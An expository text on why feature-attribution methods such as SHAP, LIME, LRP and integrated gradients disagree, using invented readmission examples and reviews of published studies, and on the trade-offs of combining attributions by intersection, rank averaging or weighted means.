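Suppose two methods explain the woman's 40% readmission risk and report these as their five largest attributions, in percentage points.

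| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart failure, +12 | Heart failure, +14 |
| 2 | Pneumonia, +8 | Diuretic, −7 |
| 3 | Diuretic, +5 | Pneumonia, +6 |
| 4 | Age, +4 | Age, +5 |
| 5 | Eye examination, +2 | Length of stay, +3 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed several ways to compare such lists:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that appear in both lists. Here it is 4/5, or 0.8.
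- Rank agreement counts only inputs that hold the same position in both lists. Heart failure and age do, so it is 0.4.
- Sign agreement counts only shared inputs whose attributions have the same sign. The diuretic fails this test, which leaves three inputs and a score of 0.6.
- Rank correlation compares how the methods order a chosen set of inputs. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated orders.

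For $n$ inputs without ties, the rank correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$. Among the four shared inputs, only pneumonia and the diuretic change places, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Neither this figure nor the feature agreement of 0.8 reflects the fact that the methods disagree about whether the diuretic raises or lowers the risk.

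Feature agreement is calculated like set similarity, but it compares an explanation with a second explanation instead of the list of true drivers, so its chance level for $d$ inputs is $k/d$. The chance level for rank agreement is $1/d$.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on criminal justice, credit, news and image data, but not on clinical data.

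For a neural network with seven inputs, the methods agreed more on which inputs were in the top five than on their positions. Random rankings would show the same pattern, with an expected feature agreement of 0.71 and rank agreement of 0.14. Rank agreement also fell as the lists got longer. Random rankings would average 0.14 at any length, so the fall suggests that the methods agreed most about the first few inputs.

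Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly. A likely reason is that the first pair measures how steeply the output responds to an input, while the second also accounts for how far the input is from zero or another baseline.

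Attribution methods disagreed severely about an LSTM that classified news articles. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units matters, which would be an argument for event classes. But the two image comparisons also involved different methods, so unit size may not explain the gap.

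In a separate online study, the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Evidence from clinical models

Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, compared global explanations of predictive models for two Brisbane hospitals. The tasks were to predict whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days and whether an adult patient would have a red flag within eight hours. The explanations came from SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition and the coefficients of a logistic regression. The figures below are derived from the paper's top-five lists.

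| Pair | Readmission: feature / rank agreement | Red flag: feature / rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and regression coefficients | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Regression coefficients and deep Taylor decomposition | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0 |

For readmission, all three methods ranked the number of previous inpatient stays first, but the SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition lists had no other predictors in common. Senior health administrators had suggested five predictors: previous inpatient stays, previous emergency visits, age, socioeconomic status and a stay of more than a day. Deep Taylor decomposition's list includes three of these and the regression's includes one. The paper says SHAP's list also includes at least three, but that list has only one clear match, previous inpatient stays, and one looser match, length of stay.

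Differences between the models may also contribute to this disagreement. Regression coefficients come from a regression, and deep Taylor decomposition requires a neural network, so the lists describe at least two different models. Brankovic and colleagues acknowledge that models can pick different inputs from a related set, but they did not compare explanations for individual patients. The other Brisbane study did, though its agreement figures are inconsistent with each other.

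Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, also compared global rankings. They combined clinical records with a telephone survey to predict diabetes from 12 inputs, then ranked the inputs by SHAP, by LIME explanations of 150 test cases, and by permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy when an input's values are shuffled among patients.

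The paper's introduction reports a highest rank correlation of 0.11, but its abstract reports 0.24 for SHAP and LIME. Recalculating from the published ranks gives 0.11 for SHAP and LIME, −0.30 for LIME and permutation importance, and −0.45 for SHAP and permutation importance. These values are consistent with the paper's p-values. None of the three correlations is statistically significant, because with 12 inputs a correlation must be above 0.576 or below −0.576.

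Some of the differences come from how the researchers combined the data. The survey had no blood tests, so they filled in the median blood glucose for about 72% of people. Shuffling a column that mostly repeats one number has little effect, and permutation importance ranked glucose 11th, although high glucose is part of the definition of diabetes. LIME ranked it third. The model was also an ensemble of three tree-based models, and the researchers' procedure for routine use applies SHAP to only one of them, the random forest. If they did the same in this comparison, SHAP explained only the random forest, while permutation importance tested the whole ensemble.

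### How two correlated inputs produce different answers

An invented model with two inputs shows how methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The model starts at a readmission risk of 10%, adds 20 percentage points for heart failure and subtracts 5 for a diuretic. Of 100 reference patients, 20 have both, 5 have only heart failure, 5 have only the diuretic and 70 have neither. The average prediction is 13.75%, and the model predicts 25% for a patient with both.

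The first four rows of the table explain that patient's prediction. For the last three rows, the model adds another 12 points when both codes are present, so the prediction is 37%.

| Model | Calculation | Heart failure | Diuretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint effect | SHAP, interventional value function | +15 | −3.75 |
| No joint effect | SHAP, conditional value function | +8.1 | +3.1 |
| No joint effect | Integrated gradients, baseline with neither code | +20 | −5 |
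| No joint effect | Integrated gradients, baseline with heart failure only | 0 | −5 |
| Joint effect | Adding the code to an empty record | +20 | −5 |
| Joint effect | SHAP, compared with an empty record | +26 | +1 |
| Joint effect | Removing the code from the full record | +32 | +7 |

In the first two rows, changing the value function reverses the sign of the diuretic's attribution. Under the conditional function, knowing that a patient takes a diuretic makes heart failure 80% likely, which raises the expected prediction from 13.75% to 21%. If heart failure is already known, learning about the diuretic lowers the expected prediction from 26% to 25%. The diuretic's attribution is the average of these two changes, +7.25 and −1, or about +3.1 percentage points.

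The next two rows show the effect of the baseline. Heart failure matters most when the baseline is someone with neither code, but contributes nothing when the baseline is someone who already has heart failure. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that switching the baseline of integrated gradients from all zeros to the average input can reverse the sign of most attributions. They consider such changes correct, provided that researchers report the baseline, because each baseline defines a different comparison.

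The last three rows differ in how much of the 12-point joint effect they include. Adding a code to an empty record includes none of it, SHAP includes half, and removing a code from the full record includes all of it. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, call these pure, partial and full effects. They prove that if two methods handle absent inputs the same way and differ only in this respect, the entire gap between them comes from interactions. They also prove that the gap between the interventional and conditional functions comes from dependence among the inputs.

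GRANITE uses these results to divide patients into groups within which the methods agree more closely. In the model without a joint effect, an evaluator could explain the prediction using only the 25 reference patients with heart failure. Both value functions then give 0 for heart failure and −1 for the diuretic. The methods agree, but the explanation now compares this patient only with others who have heart failure, so it no longer shows that heart failure raises the risk.

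Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as the result of these two causes, so their theorems do not cover every difference an evaluator may see. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy lists five choices that can change an attribution. Two of them, the value function and the reference (or baseline), appear in the first four rows. The other three are the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the patient, the altered records that LIME generates, and the rule LRP uses to divide relevance between units.

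Sampling error adds to these differences. With 20 randomly chosen reference patients, the typical error in the interventional attribution for heart failure would be about 2 points. With 300, the number Cheong and colleagues used, it would be 0.5. Using more samples removes this source of disagreement, but not the difference between +3.1 and −3.75. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilised or used far more than earlier work recommended, so sampling error is unlikely to account for most of the disagreement they found.

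### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about whether an attribution can show how a model's prediction would respond if one input changed. Sarpong and Commey take this result to mean that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but the theorem does not compare methods.

Attributions have to add up to the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average. If a model's only input is blood creatinine and these figures are 15% and 10%, creatinine must receive an attribution of +5 percentage points. It would receive the same +5 whether the predicted risk rises or falls with creatinine around the patient's current level, so the attribution cannot show whether a slightly lower reading would lower the predicted risk.

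The theorem extends this to models with many inputs and to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average or baseline prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

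The theorem also requires that the class of possible models be flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, and that the reference data include values outside the range of interest around the patient's own. Suppose someone then uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as a prediction that rises with creatinine and one that falls. Whatever rule they use,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

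Specificity here is the lowest probability, over all models in the class, of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the attribution can raise one above 0.5 without lowering the other below it.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but an attribution may still be informative about a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For a simple family of one-input formulas with a random coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign for the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. In experiments with neural networks trained on real data, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing when used to identify whether raising an input would raise the output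 and whether the output was sensitive to the input.

Attributions do, however, identify the behaviour of linear models, and a plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. The proof assumes continuous inputs, so it applies to creatinine readings but not directly to a diagnosis code that is either present or absent. The researchers say it could be extended to inputs with more than a few distinct values.

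The proof applies even when methods agree, because it uses models for which every complete and linear method gives the chosen input the same attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients could therefore agree exactly on creatinine's attribution without showing which way the prediction would move.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs cannot represent certain very simple functions of one group of correlated inputs, whereas attributions to groups can. This supports grouping related codes but does not show which groups to use.

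### When the models differ

The same method can also give different explanations for two equally accurate models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, trained on 24 datasets, for test cases in which all five models predicted the same class. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the regression. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35% had a correlation below 0.5.

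The study calls such models prediction-equivalent, but they only had to give the same yes-or-no answer. With a 50% cut-off, a model that predicts a 51% risk and one that predicts 95% would count as equivalent, even though their explanations have to account for very different predicted risks. The study also used exact TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling version of SHAP for the regression, so some of the gap may come from the different calculation methods.

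A further experiment used the same training data for each pair of models. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model accounts for the entire gap. But comparing seeds is a weak control here, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55, so models of the same type can also differ considerably.

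The main finding is still plausible, because a tree can learn a joint effect that a regression without interaction terms cannot represent. If one model relies on heart failure and another on the diuretic, faithful explanations should differ. That difference comes from the models, so it is not evidence that SHAP is unreliable.

### Investigating a disagreement

An evaluator should first check that both explanations describe the same model. Sarpong and Commey recommend then checking that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability or a log-odds score, and use the same units, such as single codes or classes. The evaluator then compares the value functions and baselines, and measures each method's sampling error by rerunning it with many more samples. Sarpong and Commey consider the disagreement substantive only if all of these match.

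The evaluator can also answer a specific question by changing the input and rerunning the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise. In the two-input model without a joint effect, removing the diuretic code from the patient's record raises the prediction from 25% to 30%, so the code lowers the prediction when heart failure stays fixed. The conditional attribution of +3.1 is calculated correctly, but a clinician would be wrong to read it as the effect of adding the code.

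Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a broader test, which is to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation. For SHAP, they compute attributions for many training cases and average them over cases with similar values of an input. This produces a curve $c_j$ for each input $j$. To predict a new case $x$, they read each curve at the case's value and add up the results:

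$$g(x) = c_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

The constant $c_0$ sets the average level. $R^2$ then measures how well $g$ matches the original model on unseen cases, as the share of the variation in the model's predictions that $g$ reproduces. A perfect match scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than predicting the average scores below 0.

The table shows average results for four types of model on 13 real datasets. A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction after setting one input to the same value in every case. Accumulated local effects add up small changes in the prediction among cases with similar values. The third column comes from shuffling the values along each curve, and the last column comes from fitting a weight for each curve to the model's predictions.

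| Explanation | $R^2$ | $R^2$ with shuffled curves | $R^2$ with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The sharp fall after shuffling shows that the score depends on the explanation's content. LIME's large gain from fitted weights suggests that many of its attributions had the wrong scale but still contained useful information. SHAP's lead depends on the data. On artificial data with independent inputs, SHAP scored 0.005 lower than partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence is the best possible sum of one-input curves in that case.

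For the 100 patients in the two-input model without a joint effect, interventional SHAP scores 1 on the test because its attributions reproduce every prediction exactly, while conditional SHAP scores 0.87. The higher score correctly goes to the version that better describes the model's formula, but 0.87 seems high for an explanation that reverses the diuretic's sign for the patient with both codes. The difference can also be negligible in practice, as on the real datasets, where the interventional and conditional versions of TreeSHAP differed by only 0.0004.

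The score measures one kind of faithfulness averaged over many cases, so it does not show whether the explanation for one patient is right. Curves that each depend on one input also cannot reproduce interactions between inputs. Selbæk and Hammer excluded datasets in which more than 60% of the columns had only two values, because they expected such data not to distinguish between the methods. Records made up of diagnosis codes often exceed that share, so the ranking in the table may not apply to them.

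Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictors against real outcomes. The predictors rebuilt from SHAP had an average AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.917 for the original models. A high score on this test does not show that an explanation makes medical sense either, because an input such as the scopolamine patch can predict an outcome without causing it. The test can confirm that an explanation correctly reports the 5 points the readmission model subtracts for a diuretic, but it would take a clinical trial to find out whether diuretics keep patients out of hospital.

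## Combining SHAP with other attribution methods

When attribution methods disagree, an evaluator can also combine their outputs into one explanation, called an attribution ensemble. Cheong and colleagues suggest combining SHAP and LRP to highlight the features on which they agree, but do not specify how.

The set similarity scores of SHAP and LRP put bounds on the share of drivers that both methods found. If SHAP finds a share $a$ of a patient's drivers and LRP finds a share $b$, both find at least $a + b - 1$ of them and at most the smaller of the two shares. On the event-driven artificial records, both methods scored 0.993 on average, so at least 98.6% of the drivers appeared in both top lists, and combining the methods could improve very little. On the sequence-driven records, the share in both lists was between 62% and 81%. On the Medicare claims, it was at most 26% and could have been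 zero, so an ensemble that kept only the shared features would have left out at least 74% of an average patient's listed risk factors there.

LRP works only for neural networks, so for an XGBoost model, SHAP would have to be combined with another method, such as LIME. Cheong and colleagues note that SHAP takes longer the more reference patients it uses, while LRP needs only one backward pass through the network per patient, though it requires custom code for each network. They see this speed as a reason to prefer LRP when clinicians need an immediate answer, for example during an operation. An ensemble of SHAP and LRP loses this advantage because it has to wait for SHAP to finish.

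### Three ways to combine two explanations

Suppose there are $K$ methods, and method $k$ gives event $j$ the attribution $\phi_j^{(k)}$. The simplest ensemble is an intersection, which keeps an event only if every method ranks it among its top $N$ by absolute attribution:

$$E = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Top}_N\bigl(\phi^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Averaging ranks gives a complete ordering instead. If $r_j^{(k)}$ is the rank of event $j$ under method $k$, again by absolute attribution, the events with the lowest mean rank come first:

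$$\bar r_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_j^{(k)}$$

A weighted mean also uses the sign and size of the attributions. Because SHAP and LRP have different units, the evaluator first divides each attribution by the sum of that method's absolute attributions:

$$\bar\phi_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{\phi_j^{(k)}}{\sum_i \bigl|\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|}, \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

*MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses this formula to combine methods such as SHAP and LIME before comparing how stable explanations are for different demographic groups.

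The table shows the results of applying all three procedures, with equal weights, to invented attributions for the woman's five events. As before, the SHAP values add up to 30 points and the LRP relevances to −0.41 on the log-odds scale.

| Event | SHAP, points | LRP relevance | Ranks (SHAP, LRP) | Mean rank | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, latest | +12 | +0.50 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | +0.31 |
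| Diuretic | +8 | −0.80 | 2, 1 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Pneumonia | +7 | +0.20 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | +0.16 |
| Heart failure, first | +4 | +0.09 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | +0.09 |
| Eye examination | −1 | −0.40 | 5, 3 | 4.0 | −0.12 |

The intersection of the two top-three lists keeps the latest heart failure code and the diuretic. Averaging the ranks and taking the top three keeps those two events and pneumonia. The weighted mean keeps the latest heart failure code, pneumonia and the eye examination. The latest heart failure code is the only event that all three procedures keep.

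The diuretic comes last in the weighted mean because its shares of +0.25 and −0.40 largely cancel. If the evaluator averaged absolute shares, the diuretic would come first with 0.33, just ahead of the latest heart failure code with 0.31. Ranks and intersections instead make the diuretic look like a point of agreement, although the methods disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk. An evaluator who uses ranks or intersections should therefore also report the signs.

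### What normalising removes

SHAP's +12 means that the latest heart failure code accounts for 12 percentage points of the woman's risk. The combined figure of +0.31 can't be read this way, because the five weighted means add up to 0.37, which is neither her risk nor the amount by which it exceeds the average.

Normalising also hides how far a patient's predicted risk is from the average. Suppose another patient has the same five events, but each SHAP value is a hundredth as large, so his predicted risk is 10.3%. His normalised SHAP values are identical to hers. A display of these values would make his events look as important as hers, even though his risk is barely above average.

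SHAP can also explain the log-odds score, which would give both methods the same units. Its attributions would still add up to the difference between the woman's score and the average score, whereas LRP's add up to the score itself. An evaluator who wants to keep the link to risk can show the SHAP values in percentage points and use LRP only to mark whether the two methods agree on direction. The display would then show +12 points for heart failure, with the same direction under LRP, and +8 points for the diuretic, with the opposite direction under LRP.

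### When averaging reduces error

Averaging is easiest to justify when the methods are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, such as two sampling-based estimates of one Shapley value. Suppose every method has the same average error, or bias, $b$. Their errors vary around this bias with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of $r$. A standard result in statistics gives the mean squared error of their average:

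$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{s^2\bigl(1 + (K-1)r\bigr)}{K}$$

The second term is the sum of $K$ variances of $s^2$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, divided by $K^2$. For two methods, it equals $0.5s^2$ if their errors are uncorrelated and $0.9s^2$ if the correlation is 0.8. The table uses a bias of 3 percentage points and a standard deviation of 4.

| Methods averaged | Error correlation | Mean squared error | Square root, points |
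|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 17.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 23.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 4.7 |

With a correlation of 0.8, a second method barely helps, and eight more add almost nothing. The bias contributes 9 to the mean squared error in every row, so adding methods cannot bring the typical error below 3 points.

What counts as a shared bias depends on whether the evaluator wants to understand the model or readmission itself. If the LSTM has learned a chance link between eye examinations and readmission, SHAP and LRP should both show it. Their average would then describe the model accurately but mislead an evaluator who wants to know what is linked to readmission in general, and adding more faithful methods would not change that. Two versions of SHAP that use the same reference patients also share any error caused by choosing unrepresentative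 patients.

Real methods rarely have equal errors. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, prove a result that does not require this. If $\phi^*$ is the true attribution and $\bar\phi$ is the plain average of the methods, then

$$(\bar\phi - \phi^*)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\bigl(\phi^{(k)} - \phi^*\bigr)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\bigl(\phi^{(k)} - \bar\phi\bigr)^2$$

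The squared error of the methods' average attribution equals their mean squared error minus the variance of their attributions. It therefore never exceeds the mean squared error, but it can exceed the squared error of the best method. Suppose the correct attribution for heart failure is 10 points, and two methods give 12 and 18. Their squared errors are 4 and 64, with a mean of 34. Their average attribution, 15 points, has a squared error of 25, which is lower than the mean but much higher than the better method's 4.

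Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, prove a similar bound and conclude that an aggregate does better than a single method. Their bound is also an average over the methods, so one of the methods could still do better than the aggregate.

They also describe alternatives to the mean. The median of the attributions is less sensitive to one extreme method. For rankings, the Kemeny–Young rule picks the order that reverses the fewest pairs of features across all the methods' rankings. Neither alternative is much use for SHAP and LRP alone, because a majority needs at least three methods to form. The median of two numbers is usually their mean, and when two rankings differ, the Kemeny–Young rule produces a tie that includes both.

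### Tests on image models

Rieger and Hansen tested averaging explanations on five image classifiers. They divided each image into segments, removed the segments in order of relevance, and scored each explanation by how quickly the network's output fell. Single methods scored between 67 and 86. The plain average of five gradient-based methods beat the best single method by 0.5 to 3.3 points on four networks and tied with guided backpropagation at 80.9 on the fifth. On small images of handwritten digits, the average was about as good as the best single methods.

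Before averaging, Rieger and Hansen discarded negative values and scaled each explanation to add up to 1. With patient records, discarding negative values would remove every event that lowers the risk. If they were kept, dividing the woman's LRP relevances by their total of −0.41 would reverse every sign. Keeping the negative values and dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids both problems.

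A second version divides each feature's score by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, which lowers the scores of features on which the methods disagree. It scored at most 0.5 points higher than the plain average, probably because the constant was ten times the average standard deviation. With a constant that large, a feature with three times the usual disagreement lost only 23% of its score compared with a feature on which all the methods agreed.

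The average was also harder to manipulate. Rieger and Hansen slightly changed 100 images so that the explanation of each would resemble that of a different image. The changes raised the correlation with the target explanation by 0.81 for LRP alone, but by only 0.54 for an average of LRP, plain gradients and guided backpropagation.

Equal weights are a poor choice when some methods suit a particular model better than others. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, therefore choose new weights for every prediction. One version minimises infidelity, the average squared gap between what the attributions imply and what the model does when the input changes:

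$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi^{w} - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi^{w}$ is the weighted mean and $I$ is a random change to the input. If $x$ records each code as 1 or 0 and $I$ removes some of the codes, $I^{\top}\phi^{w}$ is the sum of the removed codes' attributions. For example, SHAP attributes a total of 15 points to the woman's diuretic and pneumonia codes. If removing both codes lowers her predicted risk by only 3 points, the squared gap is 144.

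The best weights cannot do worse than the best single method on the changes used to choose them, because one option is to give that method a weight of 1. Decker and colleagues used 50 random changes to choose the weights and 200 new ones to test them. The table shows the infidelity (lower is better) of seven methods on five image classifiers.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimised weights |
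|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average was worse than the best single method on all five networks, most clearly on DeiT, where several of the seven methods did badly. This is the situation in the example with 12 and 18 points. Rieger and Hansen's more favourable results came from different methods and a different score, so averaging does not reliably beat a good single method.

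The optimised weights did better than both on every network. They also did best on ResNet18 when the test replaced pixels with zeros, although Decker and colleagues had used blurring to choose the weights. But optimising the weights for one property can worsen another. When the researchers optimised for stability under small changes to the input, infidelity was higher than with the plain average on three of the five networks.

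The best weights varied between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. If the same is true of patient records, a hospital would have to optimise the weights for each patient, which takes extra time, instead of using a fixed mixture of SHAP and LRP. It would also have to decide what replaces a removed code. Decker and colleagues scale importance to between 0 and 1, so a clinical version would need to restore negative values for protective events. They warn that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over to the combination.

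### What an intersection gains and misses

An intersection is stricter than an average because it excludes any feature that even one method leaves out. Suppose a record contains 25 events, of which five are true drivers and 20 are noise, and each method's top six contains four drivers and two noise events on average. Each method then selects a given driver with probability 0.8 and a given noise event with probability 0.1.

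If the two methods select events independently, both select a given driver with probability 0.64 and a given noise event with probability 0.01. If each method selects an event with probability $p$ and their selections have correlation $r$, both select it with probability $p^2 + rp(1-p)$.

| Events kept | True drivers, of 5 | Noise events, of 20 | Share that are drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method's top six | 4.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
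| In both lists, independent | 3.2 | 0.2 | 94% |
| In both lists, correlation 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 70% |
| In either list, independent | 4.8 | 3.8 | 56% |

With independent methods, taking the intersection of the two lists loses 0.8 drivers per patient and removes nine tenths of the noise. This works well for an alert that has room for only two or three reasons. For research into unknown risk factors, the union is better because the intersection discards any driver that only one method detects, which may be the most interesting result. The union is only suitable, however, if someone investigates the extra noise.

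With a correlation of 0.8, the intersection is hardly more accurate than a single list. SHAP and LRP explain the same network, so their selections are unlikely to be independent. If the LSTM relies on a noise event, both methods will tend to select it, and their agreement will reflect the model's mistake.

### Agreement on features but not on their order

Attribution methods can agree on which features matter and still rank them differently. Pratama and Tseng (August 2026) give a non-clinical example in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a study of consumer credit. They used 32,581 loan applications to build an ensemble of five models that predicts default, then ranked its 17 inputs by SHAP and by LIME.

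SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs. Two random rankings would share 5.9 on average, and would share eight or more about 5% of the time, so the 80% overlap is less impressive than it sounds. Pratama and Tseng compared the order of the eight shared inputs using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.43, with 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). LIME's most important input, owning a home, ranked only eleventh under SHAP.

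Their system averages the scaled scores of the two methods and passes the top four inputs to a language model, which writes the explanation. Pratama and Tseng conclude that averaging two conflicting rankings reflects the scaling rather than agreement between the methods. They consider an intersection or a union with equal weights more defensible. That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Eight inputs are too few to show that the two rankings are unrelated, and some of the difference may come from the choice of applicants, because the researchers used 100 for SHAP and 50 for LIME.

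Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, offer a compromise between a full ranking and an unordered set. They rank one feature above another only if it matters more in every sufficiently accurate model, and otherwise leave the pair unordered. They omit a feature if the sign of its attribution varies across these models.

They illustrate the problem with five neural networks trained on artificial data. Two of the four inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, were equally important by design at the data point being explained. Averaging the networks' SHAP values gave 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, and averaging the ranks also put $x_2$ first. Four of the five networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, but the one that ranked $x_1$ higher had the second-lowest error. The partial order places both inputs above $x_3$ but does not rank them against each other. It omits the fourth input,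 which had no effect on the outcome, because the sign of its attribution differed between networks.

An evaluator could apply the same rule to attribution methods. For the woman, SHAP and LRP differ on the diuretic's sign, so the explanation omits it. Both methods rank the latest heart failure code above all the remaining features, and pneumonia above the first heart failure code. They rank the eye examination differently relative to pneumonia and the first heart failure code, so the explanation doesn't rank it against those two. The resulting explanation makes fewer claims than any of the three earlier procedures, but both methods support every claim.

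### Pooling over models or patients

Laberge and colleagues compare one method's attributions across several models, whereas Cheong and colleagues propose combining several methods on one model. Pooling attributions across models can show whether an explanation depends on a particular training run or type of model, but it cannot correct a flaw in SHAP, because the same method is used on every model.

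A clinical example is CLL-TIM, which estimates whether a patient newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. Agius, Brieghel and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk*, built it from 28 models (13 XGBoost models, 11 forests of decision trees and 4 regressions), using data from 4,149 Danish patients. For each patient, CLL-TIM averages each feature's SHAP value over the 28 models, then lists the five features that raise the risk most and the five that lower it most.

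Averaging SHAP values across CLL-TIM's models is easier to justify than averaging SHAP and LRP. The models' SHAP values are in the same units and add up to the same kind of total. If CLL-TIM's output is the mean of its models' outputs, Shapley's conditions imply that the averaged SHAP values are the SHAP values of the ensemble, provided they are all computed with the same reference patients. However, 20 of the models predict the combined outcome, five predict treatment and three predict infection first. A feature can therefore rank highly because it predicts treatment, even when a doctor is looking for reasons to expect an infection.

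In the credit study, SHAP rankings for the five component models shared 8.6 of their top ten inputs on average, with a mean tau of 0.78. The SHAP and LIME rankings for the complete ensemble agreed less closely than this. An evaluator who compared only the models would have missed how much the ranking depended on the attribution method.

Bhatt and colleagues instead explain a prediction by averaging the SHAP values of similar patients in the training data, with more weight on the most similar ones. They tested this on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 17 measurements in intensive care records. The average distance between the explanations of similar patients fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Part of that improvement is automatic, because similar patients share many neighbours. The explanations also became more complex, with importance spread more evenly over the measurements.

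Making explanations more stable may make them less accurate for the individual patient. If most of a patient's neighbours have very low blood pressure and hers is normal, the averaged explanation may wrongly attribute her risk to her blood pressure. The published results for this method cover stability and complexity but not faithfulness, so they do not show how often this happens.

### Averaging answers to different questions

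The main objection to combining attribution methods is that they may produce different kinds of explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that some predictions have more than one correct explanation. For example, Shapley values divide credit for a prediction among all the inputs, while a minimal sufficient subset is a smallest set of inputs that is enough to produce the prediction.

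Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for anyone with heart failure, pneumonia or both, and 10% for everyone else. For a woman with both conditions, compared with a patient who has neither, the Shapley values are 15 points for each condition, or shares of 0.5 each. Heart failure alone is enough for the 40% prediction, so a method that looks for a minimal sufficient subset could correctly report shares of 1 for heart failure and 0 for pneumonia. Averaging the two methods' results gives 0.75 for heart failure and 0.25 for pneumonia. A clinician would conclude that heart failure mattered three times as much as pneumonia, but the averaged shares show neither how Shapley values divide the added risk nor which conditions are enough for the prediction.

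The same objection applies to SHAP and LRP, because they divide different totals. The error formula assumes that both methods estimate a single true attribution, so it does not justify averaging them.

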